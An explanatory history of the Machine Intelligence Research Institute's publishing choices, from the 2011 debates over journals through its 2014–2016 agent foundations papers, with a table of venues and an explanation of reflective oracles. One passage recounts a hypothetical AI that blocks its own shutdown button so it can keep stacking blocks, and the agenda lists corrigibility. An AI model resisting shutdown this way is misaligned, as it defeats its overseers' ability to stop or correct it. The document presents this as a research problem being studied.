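# MIRI's publication strategy: from academic papers to nondisclosure by default

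## MIRI, its research and the ways a result can be made public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has focused since the early 2000s on the concern that an AI much smarter than people might pursue goals its makers did not intend. From 2013 to 2018 it mainly produced mathematical research on how an idealized reasoning machine should form beliefs and make choices, and it published much of that work on its own website. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it decided to release them. Academic venues may have rejected some of MIRI's papers, and MIRI may never have submitted others, so each paper and venue has to be considered separately.

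Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, on July 27 according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, the founders wanted to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI, which was nearly the opposite of the institute's later purpose. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned to that problem. Over the following decade, much of its activity had little to do with research papers. Yudkowsky wrote long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and decision theory, which led to the community blog LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

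The institute gave up most of this around the end of 2012. Singularity University bought the Summit that December, and as part of the sale the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on January 30, 2013, together with "a singular focus on research". Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name, so it picked a general one, as university institutes do.

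Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, succeeded him on June 1, 2015, as Muehlhauser announced in *June 2015 Newsletter* (2015). In 2023, Malo Bourgon, who had been at MIRI since 2012, became chief executive, and Soares took the new post of president. He still held it in October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026). Yudkowsky has remained a senior researcher throughout. MIRI also made him chair of the board in the 2023 reshuffle, to reflect the "de facto reality" that his views strongly influence its strategy.

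According to its review of 2014, MIRI had only four full-time technical researchers, up from one, and received about $1.24 million in donations that year. The people it later employed, as listed in *Our Team*, included Scott Garrabrant, who had a mathematics PhD from UCLA; Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who was on leave from a doctorate at Berkeley; and Benya Fallenstein, who had a bachelor's degree from Vienna. Academics publish partly because hiring and promotion depend on it. Researchers paid from MIRI's donations had much less of that incentive, which is one reason to hesitate before treating the absence of a journal article as a failure.

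### Agent foundations

MIRI's mathematical research is called agent foundations, after the agenda that Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an ideal agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose between actions, how it should treat facts it has not had time to work out, and when it can trust a successor smarter than itself. MIRI calls the problem of facts not yet worked out logical uncertainty, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Suppose a program knows how to compute pi but has not yet reached the 87,653rd digit. A probability of one in ten that this digit is a 7 seems right, but ordinary probability theory rules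 it out. The theory requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that fact, as it implies every fact of arithmetic, so the program must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same law forces the probability to zero. MIRI wanted a theory of probability that would also apply to reasoners that have not finished such calculations.

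Soares (2018) acknowledged that solving such problems would not tell anyone how to build a safe AI. The aim was what MIRI calls deconfusion, which Soares described as being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares also conceded that, for the time being, people had to judge this kind of progress mostly from abstract argument, with few working demonstrations. This makes the work an awkward fit for machine learning conferences, where reviewers tend to look for a method that measurably outperforms the last one.

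The agenda also spanned several disciplines. Philosophers have long written about decision theory, and logicians have worked on probabilities for logical sentences since the 1950s. Trust in a smarter successor runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a subject for specialists in mathematical logic. Soares and Fallenstein also chose their topics partly because they were "uncrowded", meaning few people worked on them. This is a sensible way for a staff of four to pick problems, but it also means there are few qualified referees and few readers who already care.

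### Where a result can go

In most fields, journal publications count most. An editor sends the paper to one or two outside specialists, who recommend acceptance, rejection or revision. *Choosing a venue* (Ernst, 2006), a guide for computer scientists, describes the ideal journal referee as someone who spends days on a paper and verifies its proofs. But Ernst warns that in computer science the reviews alone can take years to come back.

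Philosophy journals are quicker than that. In the British Philosophical Association's *Journal Survey*, editors of 38 of them reported an average review time of 2.7 months. PJIP's *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project (2019-2023)* collects authors' own reports, which range from about 1.5 months at *Ergo* to 3.7 at *Philosophical Studies*. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most prestigious, is slower and more selective. Authors there waited 7.7 months for a response, according to APA Journal Surveys' *Journal of Philosophy*, and 137 of the 181 first verdicts they reported were rejections. The true rejection rate may be higher, since the American Philosophical Association (2024) warns of a widespread belief that such surveys overstate acceptance rates. Publication gives a paper specialist readers and a credential that other academics recognize.

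In computer science, by contrast, the most prestigious outlet is generally the refereed conference, as Communications of the ACM's *Computer Science Should Stay Young* explains. A committee of researchers judges all the papers submitted by a single deadline and answers within a few months. Ernst puts the acceptance rate at good conferences at around 10 percent, at least in software engineering, and says that more people read conference proceedings than journals. Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, examined citations of over 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers and also found that the discipline values conferences more highly. A journal version follows only sometimes, according to Communications of the ACM's *Journals for Certification*, while other fields "place no value on conference publication". So the lack of a journal article is weak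 evidence of anything when a MIRI paper is about machine learning, but stronger evidence when the paper is about decision theory and its natural audience is philosophers.

Conference review is shallower than journal review. Ernst notes that conference referees may trust a proof without checking it. Conference review is also inconsistent. In 2014 the organizers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference since renamed NeurIPS, sent a tenth of the submissions through two separate refereeing processes. The decisions matched for about 74 percent of the papers, but only about half of the papers accepted in one process were also accepted in the other.

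A workshop is a small meeting, usually held alongside a main conference, with lighter, faster review and a higher acceptance rate than the conference. The readers of workshop papers are mainly the attendees. Ernst recommends workshops particularly to people starting a research career.

An organization can also skip outside review and publish a paper on its own as a technical report. The report appears as soon as the authors finish it and reaches people who already follow the organization. MIRI released the 2014 agenda this way, labeled "technical report 2014–8" on its first page, along with the companion paper on logical uncertainty that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced. A preprint gets no more checking than a technical report but reaches more people, because the authors post it on a public server, usually arXiv, where researchers in the field look for new work. *Logical Induction* appeared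 as a preprint in September 2016. The full version is more than 120 pages, too long for an ordinary conference, and the authors also prepared an abridged version.

A forum post is the quickest way to make a result public. MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2015 as a public site for technical discussion, and the Alignment Forum took over its role in 2018. Other users check a post only after it appears, if at all, and nearly all of them are already interested in AI alignment. Even so, Garrabrant developed two mathematical results on logical uncertainty in a series of forum posts before the results became papers, according to a footnote in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*.

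The same work can appear in several of these outlets. MIRI released its research agenda as a technical report in December 2014, and later updated *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) to add that Springer would print the text in a 2017 anthology. According to comments on MIRI's research published by Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, a 2014 MIRI paper on a self-improving program's trust in its successors went through peer review and then to a small conference on artificial general intelligence. MIRI's own tallies do not help much in separating the outlets. Its review of 2014 gives a single total of 14 technical papers and reports, including a sequence of blog posts counted as one "semi-technical" report. To find out how many had an outside referee, one has to look up each one.

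### Why a result might be missing

Someone might not find a MIRI result in academic discussion for any of five reasons. The absence alone does not show which reason applies, but each leaves different evidence.

1. *MIRI submitted the result and a venue rejected it.* The evidence would be a decision letter, a referee's report or an author's account of one. Journals do not publish lists of what they turn down, so it nearly always has to come from the authors. One rejection shows little about academia's attitude, given that most submissions to a top philosophy journal fail and that a second NIPS committee would have thrown out half of what the first let in. Several rejections for the same reason would show a good deal more.

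2. *MIRI never submitted it.* Here the best evidence is a statement from the people who decided. Soares's aside in 2018 about "not putting a lot of time into writing papers these days" is testimony of this kind. A paper that stops at the technical report stage is suggestive but inconclusive, because from outside an unreported rejection looks exactly the same.

3. *MIRI submitted it in a form that did not suit the venue.* It might have been too long, or full of house vocabulary, or silent about the literature the referees knew. Reports that object to the presentation and leave the central claim alone would point this way, and so would acceptance of the same idea after a rewrite. Often no such evidence exists, even in the authors' own files. In the PJIP figures, authors had a 34 percent chance of getting comments from *Mind* and 26 percent from *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, against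 99 percent at *Synthese*.

4. *A venue published it and academics ignored it.* The test is whether people outside MIRI and its circle cited the paper or replied to it. The fair comparison is with other papers from the same venue and year, since plenty of perfectly good papers attract hardly any citations.

5. *MIRI deliberately withheld it.* This differs from never submitting, because a technical report on a public website is open to anyone who cares to read it. The evidence for withholding is MIRI's own word, in its 2018 policy or in a later release. Outsiders cannot inspect a secret result, so they cannot say whether academia would have welcomed it, or whether it amounted to much.

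Prejudice against an outside institute with an unusual mission could lead a philosophy journal to reject a paper, but anonymous review limits this. All 40 journals that answered the British Philosophical Association's question about anonymity hide the author's name from referees. But only 14 hide it from editors, who can reject a paper without sending it to anyone. Hiding the name is also less effective when the same text has been on MIRI's website for a year under its authors' names.

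The hardest cases are those where one explanation causes another. An author who expects a rejection may not submit, and an author who has had two rejections may stop trying. The record then shows only that MIRI never submitted the paper, even though the reason was the response it expected from academia. A statement of why the authors held back, preferably from the time, would distinguish this from indifference to journals, but it would establish only what they expected, and they could have been wrong about the referees.

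## The 2011 argument over publishing in journals

In March 2011, shortly before he became an intern at the institute (then called the Singularity Institute, or SIAI), Luke Muehlhauser posted *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011) on LessWrong. He had been reading about machine ethics, the academic field concerned with making machines behave morally, and thought it had not yet caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. He partly blamed the institute, which had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals after ten years. He argued that academics had missed its ideas because it had not shared them in academic language or in the journals academics read. Within weeks, he reversed his position.

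### The case for journals

Muehlhauser expected four main benefits. Donors who know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article would take the institute more seriously. The institute would also look more credible and less like a cult. Staff would spend less time on questions like why one can't simply program an AI to maximize human happiness, because they could point people to a short, well-referenced answer. And capable researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky, or who would not spend time on work that had skipped peer review, might begin to help. The March post also listed a fifth benefit, that journals would bring valid criticism, which Muehlhauser left out when he repeated the argument in December.

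Most of the post was practical advice on writing for a journal. Muehlhauser's main example was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on giving an AI the goals people would have if they knew more and had "grown up farther together". In the essay, someone looking for a diamond guesses that it is in box A, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which the person wants box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had a large literature on what people would want if fully informed, and that a journal would expect the author to cite that literature and use its terms.

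The essay also used "extrapolation" for two things that philosophers distinguish. In the box example, the person wants the diamond and is only mistaken about how to get it. But Yudkowsky also extrapolated to what people would want if they had grown up under different conditions, which would change their ultimate goals too. Muehlhauser thought mainstream journals would reject a paper that blended the two without justification. A rewrite could fix that problem, though, and Yudkowsky had not written the essay for a journal.

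Yudkowsky was unenthusiastic, replying that philosophers were not the audience. He wanted to reach the general public and competent researchers working on general AI, and said of any philosopher with something to contribute, "let them rewrite it in English". Muehlhauser answered that those AI researchers read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, which expected the style Muehlhauser was recommending. When another reader asked why the institute wasn't already publishing this way, Yudkowsky said that only he and Carl Shulman could write such papers, and he was busy with a book. A LessWrong commenter also recalled Yudkowsky writing, roughly, that academia had not rejected his ideas and that he had never done the work to get its attention. This account is second-hand, but it fits what he said in March.

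### The case against

Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April, and on April 10 he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011), which was little more than a list of four points. A reader asked whether a fuller argument would follow, and he said he probably wouldn't take the time. The fuller argument came in December, when he was executive director and answered a question about the institute's lack of rigor. As Muehlhauser explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), the lack of journal articles had once been his own largest concern about the institute. He now had four reasons for not pushing harder:

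- More people read Yudkowsky's blog posts, or the preprints on the website of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, than read the journals.
- In many cases most of a writer's time goes into "tweaking" an article after a journal has accepted it.
- Reviewers are biased, and they dislike things that sound weird.
- Publication takes somewhere between four months and two years.

In December, the delay replaced a point from April that the institute could more easily collaborate with established academics who already knew how to get published, as Shulman had been doing. Muehlhauser told a commenter that Shulman usually appeared in the acknowledgments of the resulting papers, so a list of the institute's publications would not include this work.

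Only the point about reviewers is a reason to expect rejection. The points about labor and delay are about the burden of publishing, and the one about readers is about how much a journal adds.

The readership argument is a weak reason not to publish, because an author can post a paper online and also send it to a journal. Commenters raised this in April, and one guessed that Bostrom's preprints had gone on to be published. The evidence on which format had more influence was also mixed. Shulman had just read a dissertation by a philosophy student at Rutgers, one of the top departments, whose three stated inspirations were John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which had not been published in a journal. Shulman still favored publishing in mainstream venues. Another commenter had checked Google Scholar and found that Yudkowsky's two chapters in a volume Bostrom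 co-edited had overtaken his older and popular online introduction to Bayesian reasoning in citations. Citations mostly measure academic use, so the blog posts may well have had more readers overall, but the goal in the March post was to reach academics.

The time that publishing takes was a more serious objection for an organization this small. Muehlhauser said it took "dozens and dozens and dozens of hours" that staff could not spend on new ideas. He was probably relying on other people's experience, since he had written in March that he had never published in a philosophy journal, largely because he hadn't tried. Some of those hours also improve the work, and one commenter noted in April that a reviewer's detailed criticisms tend to turn a pretty good paper into a really good one.

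Delay matters less because the institute posted most of its peer-reviewed papers as preprints once they were written, as Muehlhauser himself noted in 2012. People could read these papers while the institute waited for the credential of formal publication.

Muehlhauser cited the Polymath Project to support his preference for speed. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, after which Gowers announced that they had probably solved a harder problem that included the original. Muehlhauser said that the institute had already done much the same, if more slowly, when Yudkowsky blogged about open problems in decision theory and readers proposed solutions. The comparison is generous, since Gowers and another contributor, Terence Tao, had both won the Fields Medal.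 Mathematicians also largely agree on when a problem is solved, while people still disagree about what a correct answer in decision theory would look like, which makes criticism from outside the group more valuable there.

### What the institute had submitted

Muehlhauser did not mention a rejected manuscript in April or December, but the institute had been trying to publish. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. According to Karnofsky's notes (2011), they described a "push to get published in traditional academic journals" as one of the ways they were challenging themselves. Shulman and Anna Salamon were looking for places that might take the group's ideas, and Peter de Blanc, a research fellow, had submitted a paper to that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. In March, Muehlhauser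 said the institute was also "pushing pretty hard" on a Springer volume about the singularity.

So staff were submitting work, but the two outlets they named were a conference and an edited book. Nobody mentioned a rejection from a journal, though this would have been the obvious time to do so. Muehlhauser probably decided journals were a poor use of time before any had accepted or rejected the institute's work. His claim about reviewers may still have been right, but the institute could have tested it by submitting to one of the journals he had listed in March as regularly publishing on machine ethics, such as *Ethics and Information Technology* or *AI & Society*.

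A shortage of writers was a bigger obstacle than referees or publication delays. Muehlhauser estimated in December that the institute had "something like 30-40 papers just waiting to be written". He said "the conceptual work has been done", and he repeatedly asked people who could turn blog posts, emails and conversations into papers to contact him. His own promotion had left the research team with one fewer member. Most of this material had not yet become working papers, so referees and publication delays cannot have been holding it back. His estimate is impossible to check, and it is easy to believe that the conceptual work for a paper is finished when nobody has tried to write it.

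Some readers were unconvinced for this reason. One asked where the progress was and suggested that the discipline of submitting Yudkowsky's decision theory draft to a journal would help. "I couldn't agree more," Muehlhauser replied. He said he talked almost nonstop inside the institute about the need to publish its research, and that the lack of publications might be many people's real reason for dismissing the institute. In the same Q&A he had said that the institute should publish more both in and out of journals, and that a working paper was sometimes worth developing into an article if the effort and delay were modest. He objected to making journals the main outlet.

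### Early worries about dangerous results

The person who had asked about rigor wanted to see a textbook on the mathematics of safe AI within 15 years. Muehlhauser liked the idea but said the textbook should not explain how to build highly dangerous AI systems. He argued that if a scientist made an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people, nobody would want the instructions published.

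The institute had already raised this worry in February, when Karnofsky suggested that it prove itself with patents or commercial products. Its representatives answered that releasing knowledge generally useful for building advanced AI could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky doubted this, because he thought people with real insight into AI should be able to produce something harmless and impressive along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software.

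After the December Q&A, one commenter predicted that the institute would consider most of its real progress too dangerous to release. Another pointed out that the institute needed funders and researchers to take it seriously, and would be withholding the evidence that might persuade them. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was dangerous and said that quite a lot could be done in the open. He mentioned a public document on open problems that the institute was trying to write. In 2011 the institute generally wanted to publish, except where it feared helping others build dangerous AI. That fear became the basis for a general policy only in 2018.

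### The 2012 argument about papers

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He asked for clear answers to his objections to its case about AI, more impressive endorsements, and achievements that outsiders could recognize. He also said that its number of publications per person "seems low". He offered to read up to 50,000 words of official response, which did not have to be peer reviewed.

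Karnofsky's position complicates the prediction about donors. He counted publications among the impressive things the institute lacked, but in the 2011 interview he had called philosophy, the field of its existing publications, "of questionable relevance". A few articles in philosophy journals might have done little to change his mind.

The argument about journals resumed on LessWrong in June 2012, when a contributor argued that academic papers are a terrible way to discuss ideas because they appear months or years late, hardly anyone reads them, people outside universities often can't get access, and academia rewards conformity. Muehlhauser agreed that the thinking happened outside papers. The day before, he had spent three hours discussing safe AI with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Paul Christiano, and he thought they had covered more than a 20-page paper could.

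But he now defended papers for other purposes. Many capable people, he argued, are extremely busy and use peer review to choose what to read. Famous scientists, for example, receive a steady stream of supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity, so checking whether a paper has passed review saves them a lot of time. Papers also saved the staff from explaining everything in person, gave the institute some prestige, showed that it could do serious research, and forced its authors to write clearly and connect their claims to existing work. He had not thought to list producing original research.

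His critic asked for examples of people who filtered this way and had gone on to help. Muehlhauser said he was still gathering data and lacked permission to share most of it, but he named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny as people who had become interested in existential risk through Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste*. This shows that a paper can recruit people, but not that they needed to see a journal's approval first. Another commenter said that Bostrom's papers had drawn them in partly because of peer review, but mostly because the papers were clear, rigorous and self-contained. An author could write that way without a journal, although Muehlhauser replied to a similar point that Yudkowsky found such writing very difficult.

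Muehlhauser also said that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts. On conformity, he now said that plenty of journals were likely to publish the institute's kind of paper and that some already had. By then he had been through review with two chapters for the Springer volume. He used the reviewers' useful comments, ignored the useless ones and published what he considered significantly better papers. If a journal demanded 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve a paper, he said, the institute could submit it elsewhere.

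He mentioned only one possible rejection, of a paper he and Bostrom had written for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. He thought the magazine might turn it down because it was too philosophical and they had no room to answer all the common objections. In that case, he said, they might publish it somewhere else.

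## The papers of 2014 to 2016 and where they appeared

In October 2013 Karnofsky called a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser because he often found MIRI's strategy hard to understand. Two Stanford researchers who shared his doubts also came: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysics postdoc who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI had by then turned to technical research, and one of their disagreements was about how to involve academics in it. According to MIRI's published summary, Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description of a problem would be enough, since academics know how to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to "crispify" a problem until it was 50 or 80 percent solved before anyone else could work on it.

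Yudkowsky's example was the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty that a program reasoning by proof has in trusting a successor that uses the same axioms. In the edited transcript, he guessed that stating this problem had been about half the work. Steinhardt agreed that Yudkowsky's approach would attract more people to MIRI, because someone who receives a problem that is 80 percent solved can get a paper with little work. Amodei's proposal would have required few resources from MIRI if it worked, but Yudkowsky said that testing it would take resources and that he didn't expect it to succeed.

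The group then tested it on a small scale, more or less by accident. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent that would keep its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand instructions or so and stops when it reads a 1. Yudkowsky said this had nothing to do with agency. An AI whose goal is to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks has a reason to put its hand in front of the button, because being switched off means a shorter stack. He wanted an agent without that reason. After several more rounds, Steinhardt said he understood but thought other problems had to come first. His first attempt at formalizing the English description had missed the point, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but one conversation was enough to correct the misunderstanding, after which they still disagreed about priorities.

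Yudkowsky also said that much of his strategy came from the experience of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. According to MIRI's transcript, he said, "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work." One institute's failure with a different subject is weak evidence about how computer scientists would respond to MIRI.

Steinhardt gave Muehlhauser more specific advice on January 21, 2014, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He thought MIRI's culture and writing style put researchers off more than any gap in their knowledge did. He said MIRI could start from people's growing reliance on autonomous software and then point to a well-defined next difficulty, so that nobody would first need to accept its views on self-improving AI. Muehlhauser had already drafted a similar pitch, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people feared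 that it would draw researchers into work of little value. The workshops had given him a similar worry, that people who approached MIRI's problems as puzzles for a math journal could work all day on something close to the topic and produce nothing useful for safe AI.

Steinhardt did not think better presentation would help with decision theory. He said he didn't know how to convince AI researchers that it was relevant, because he doubted it himself. A referee who shared this view might understand a MIRI paper, have no prejudice against the institute, and still reject the paper.

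### The research agenda and the forum

In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser reported hearing that AI researchers now wanted to see a technical agenda and to know how they and their students could help. MIRI planned to leave most public outreach to university groups at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere, and to focus on research, recruiting and fundraising. Recruiting would take priority where it conflicted with building a wider academic field, because Muehlhauser thought that this research was best done as a full-time job and that only MIRI was offering such jobs.

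The plan had no target for journal or conference papers. It mentioned two periodicals, *Notices of the AMS* and *Communications of the ACM*, but only as places to advertise. It did promise an overview of the research problems, which became the agent foundations agenda of that December. Soares and Fallenstein supported the overview with six papers and an annotated bibliography. The six papers covered:

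- how an agent can model a world that contains it;
- decision theory;
- logical uncertainty;
- trust in a smarter successor, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection;
- corrigibility, meaning that an AI does not resist correction or shutdown;
- how an AI could learn human values.

MIRI's approach was a compromise between the two positions of October 2013. MIRI first put much effort into making open problems precise, as Yudkowsky had insisted, and then described them for outsiders, as Amodei had suggested.

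MIRI then opened a public forum for this research, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF), on March 18, 2015, after several months of private use; it already had posts by Fallenstein, Soares, Christiano and others, according to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). One purpose was to make a better impression on academics. The LessWrong announcement, *New forum for MIRI research*, explained that researchers whom MIRI had sent to LessWrong wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter next to decision theory.

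The forum's rules caused an argument the same week, because a draft listed recent advances in AI and machine learning as off topic. One reader called this an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and said that theory and practice nearly always advance together. He suggested starting with something like an advertising system that shows whisky ads to alcoholics, and working out how to constrain it by its makers' values. A MIRI contributor replied that such a project would be welcome, as would a post on whether deep learning can learn human values. But she defended first solving the problem for a computer with unlimited processing power, arguing that anyone who couldn't do that would struggle with a real one. The final rule allowed machine learning when a post applied it directly to MIRI's topics. Even so, the forum was for mathematicians, and machine learning researchers had little reason to visit.

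### Soares's goals for 2015

Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 11, 2015, ten days after he became executive director. He said the biggest change under him would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". MIRI would usually deal with AI researchers who disagreed with it by publishing papers and attending conferences. His measures of MIRI's success included forum posts, papers written, papers in conferences or journals, papers in high-prestige ones, and technical results by people MIRI did not employ. They also included progress on the core problems, but he called that "a very fuzzy metric", so he also tracked things he could count.

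Soares also said that journals had turned down several of MIRI's papers because of their "weird AI motivation". He explained that people had seen this research as kooky until the previous year, which made mainstream publication difficult. Muehlhauser had not mentioned any such rejections in 2011, so they probably came later. Soares was in a position to know, so his statement is good evidence that journals turned some papers down. It is weaker evidence about why, because he named no paper or journal, and an author's one-line summary of a referee's report can leave out other objections.

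Soares expected less of this because interest in AI risk had surged after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The bigger problem was now finding people to write. Three researchers had to run workshops, assess recruits, attend conferences, produce results, write them up and get them published. For 2015 he predicted "a small handful of peer reviewed papers" and a larger handful of technical reports, and he hoped for more and better publications from 2016.

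Someone also asked whether MIRI's ideas might help others build unsafe AI. In 2015, Soares conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring advanced AI closer, but he still planned to publish more. He thought the faster progress was worth the risk because he preferred ten years that ended with well-understood systems to twenty made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

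### The papers by outlet

Malo Bourgon (2016) listed MIRI's technical papers, with their authors and outlets, in a review of its work in 2015. The table below follows that list and adds the 2014 paper on self-reference, which appeared at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other conferences are Logic, Rationality and Interaction (LORI), Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) and Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The workshops were held alongside the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). "Outside author" includes MIRI's research associates, who worked at other institutions and were paid by MIRI for part of their time. The table gives the outlets known when Bourgon wrote, shortly before MIRI posted *Logical Induction*.

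| Outlet | MIRI staff only | At least one outside author |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report only | *Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty*; *Vingean Reflection*; *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*; *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* | None |
| Preprint only | *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem*; *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | *Inductive Coherence* |
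| Edited book | The agent foundations agenda (due in 2017) | None |
| AAAI workshop | *Quantilizers* (2016) | *Corrigibility* (2015); *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* (2015); *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016); *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) |
| Smaller or specialist conference | *Problems of Self-Reference* (AGI 2014); *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (AGI 2015); *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (AGI 2015) | *Reflective Oracles* (LORI 2015); *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (ITP 2015); *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (AGI 2016) |
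| Leading conference | None | *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (UAI 2016); *Safely Interruptible Agents* (UAI 2016) |

Fourteen of the 21 papers were published outside MIRI and the preprint server, but none in a journal. Bourgon's review includes one journal article, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but it is about competition between AI developers and so falls outside the technical work. It was a MIRI technical report in 2013 and later appeared in *AI & Society*, one of the journals Muehlhauser had recommended in 2011.

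Nine of the ten papers with an outside author appeared at a meeting, compared with four of the 11 that staff wrote alone, or five counting the agenda's appearance in a book. Both UAI papers had an outsider as first author. *Safely Interruptible Agents* was by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, neither of whom was on MIRI's staff, though Armstrong was an associate. The staff therefore co-wrote only one paper at a leading conference.

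One likely reason is that researchers at universities need publications and know how to get them. An outside author also gave MIRI another person to do the writing, which Soares said it lacked. But the papers also differ in kind. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem* is a tutorial, and the other three technical reports set out open problems for the agenda. Staff may never have considered these four for a conference. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem*, however, Andrew Critch proved that programs with limited resources can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code.

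MIRI's total for 2014 consists of 13 named papers and the series of blog posts. At least five of the papers later appeared at an outside meeting or in a book, and the table lists those five. It omits the other eight because the review gives only their titles. The total for 2013 was ten, but seven of those were unusually short reports written right after a workshop.

Soares's prediction for 2015 was about right. Bourgon's review lists six papers at outside meetings that year and six in 2016, but the 2016 venues were better, with two papers at UAI. MIRI's researchers and collaborators also wrote 139 top-level posts on IAFF in 2015. Several lines of work had no paper by the time of the review. Vanessa Kosoy's large body of work on logical uncertainty was mostly on the forum. Bourgon marked as "formally unpublished" both Fallenstein's results on decision theory and those of Garrabrant and others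 on logical counterfactuals.

### A forum idea that reached a leading conference

The grain of truth paper began with a question about how perfect reasoners could predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced this question with the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can read the other's code. If the first chooses heads, the second can predict this and will choose tails. But the first can predict that too, and will switch to tails. No pair of choices is stable, so the programs cannot both predict correctly. If each tries to simulate the other, they run forever.

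Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players randomize. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium in Matching Pennies is for both players to choose heads half the time. But game theorists have to list the players separately from the rest of the world, and MIRI wanted an agent that could treat other agents as ordinary parts of its environment.

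In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can ask questions it could not answer by itself. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, but it cannot do this in general for programs that use a halting oracle themselves. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same reflective oracle. A program gives it the code of a machine M and a probability p, and in effect asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. For machines that always halt and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

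- If P(M returns 1) > p, the oracle answers 1.
- If P(M returns 1) < p, the oracle answers 0.
- If P(M returns 1) = p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The third rule prevents a paradox. A machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability above one half, then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the machine would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would fail in the same way. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the machine returns 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer when that happens.

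An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be their payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The probability is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff, so the agent takes whichever action the oracle returns. In Matching Pennies, each player's query depends on what the other will do, and the oracle can answer both consistently only if each player chooses heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The oracle supplies the randomness that game theorists usually assume.

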